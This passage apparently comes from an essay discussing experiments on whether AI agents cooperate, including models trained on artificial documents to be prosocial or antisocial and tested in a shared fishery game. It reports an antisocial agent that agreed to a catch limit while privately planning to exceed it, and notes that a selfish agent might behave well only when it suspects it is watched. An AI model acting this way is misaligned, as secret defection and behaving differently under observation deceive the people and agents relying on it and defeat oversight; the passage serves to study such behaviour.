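| conduct only | shrinks | stays |
| values as well | shrinks | shrinks |

The gap could also shrink because the group-minded copies became ruthless, so researchers would have to record which copies had changed. They would also have to hide that the safe games were tests, since a capable selfish agent might behave well if it suspected someone was watching. A stricter version of the experiment would train agents from scratch without any human writing, though such agents are currently much less capable in most respects.

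*Social Priors* (2026) reports an experiment that used artificial documents to train models to hold different attitudes towards others, then placed them in a shared fishery. Groups with prosocial training sustained the fishery for substantially longer than groups with antisocial training. In one game, an antisocial agent took 30 tons in the first month while four others took 10 each. It then agreed to a limit of 10 tons but privately planned to take 12, reasoning that the others might excuse the small excess as a mistake. The other four could sustain the fishery on their own, but no group with such an agent lasted twelve months.

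This suggests that training can make models of similar ability behave very differently. The match in ability is imperfect, because the trained models sometimes broke the game's format or wrote text that resembled their training documents. Repeating the experiment with increasingly capable models would help show whether the difference in behavior shrinks.

Making the agents unequal would also help. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a simulation in which one agent has the right to take everything remaining in a shared pool. If that agent left enough for the others when nobody could stop or punish it, and had not learned this restraint from people, that would be much stronger evidence that capability leads to respect for the weak.
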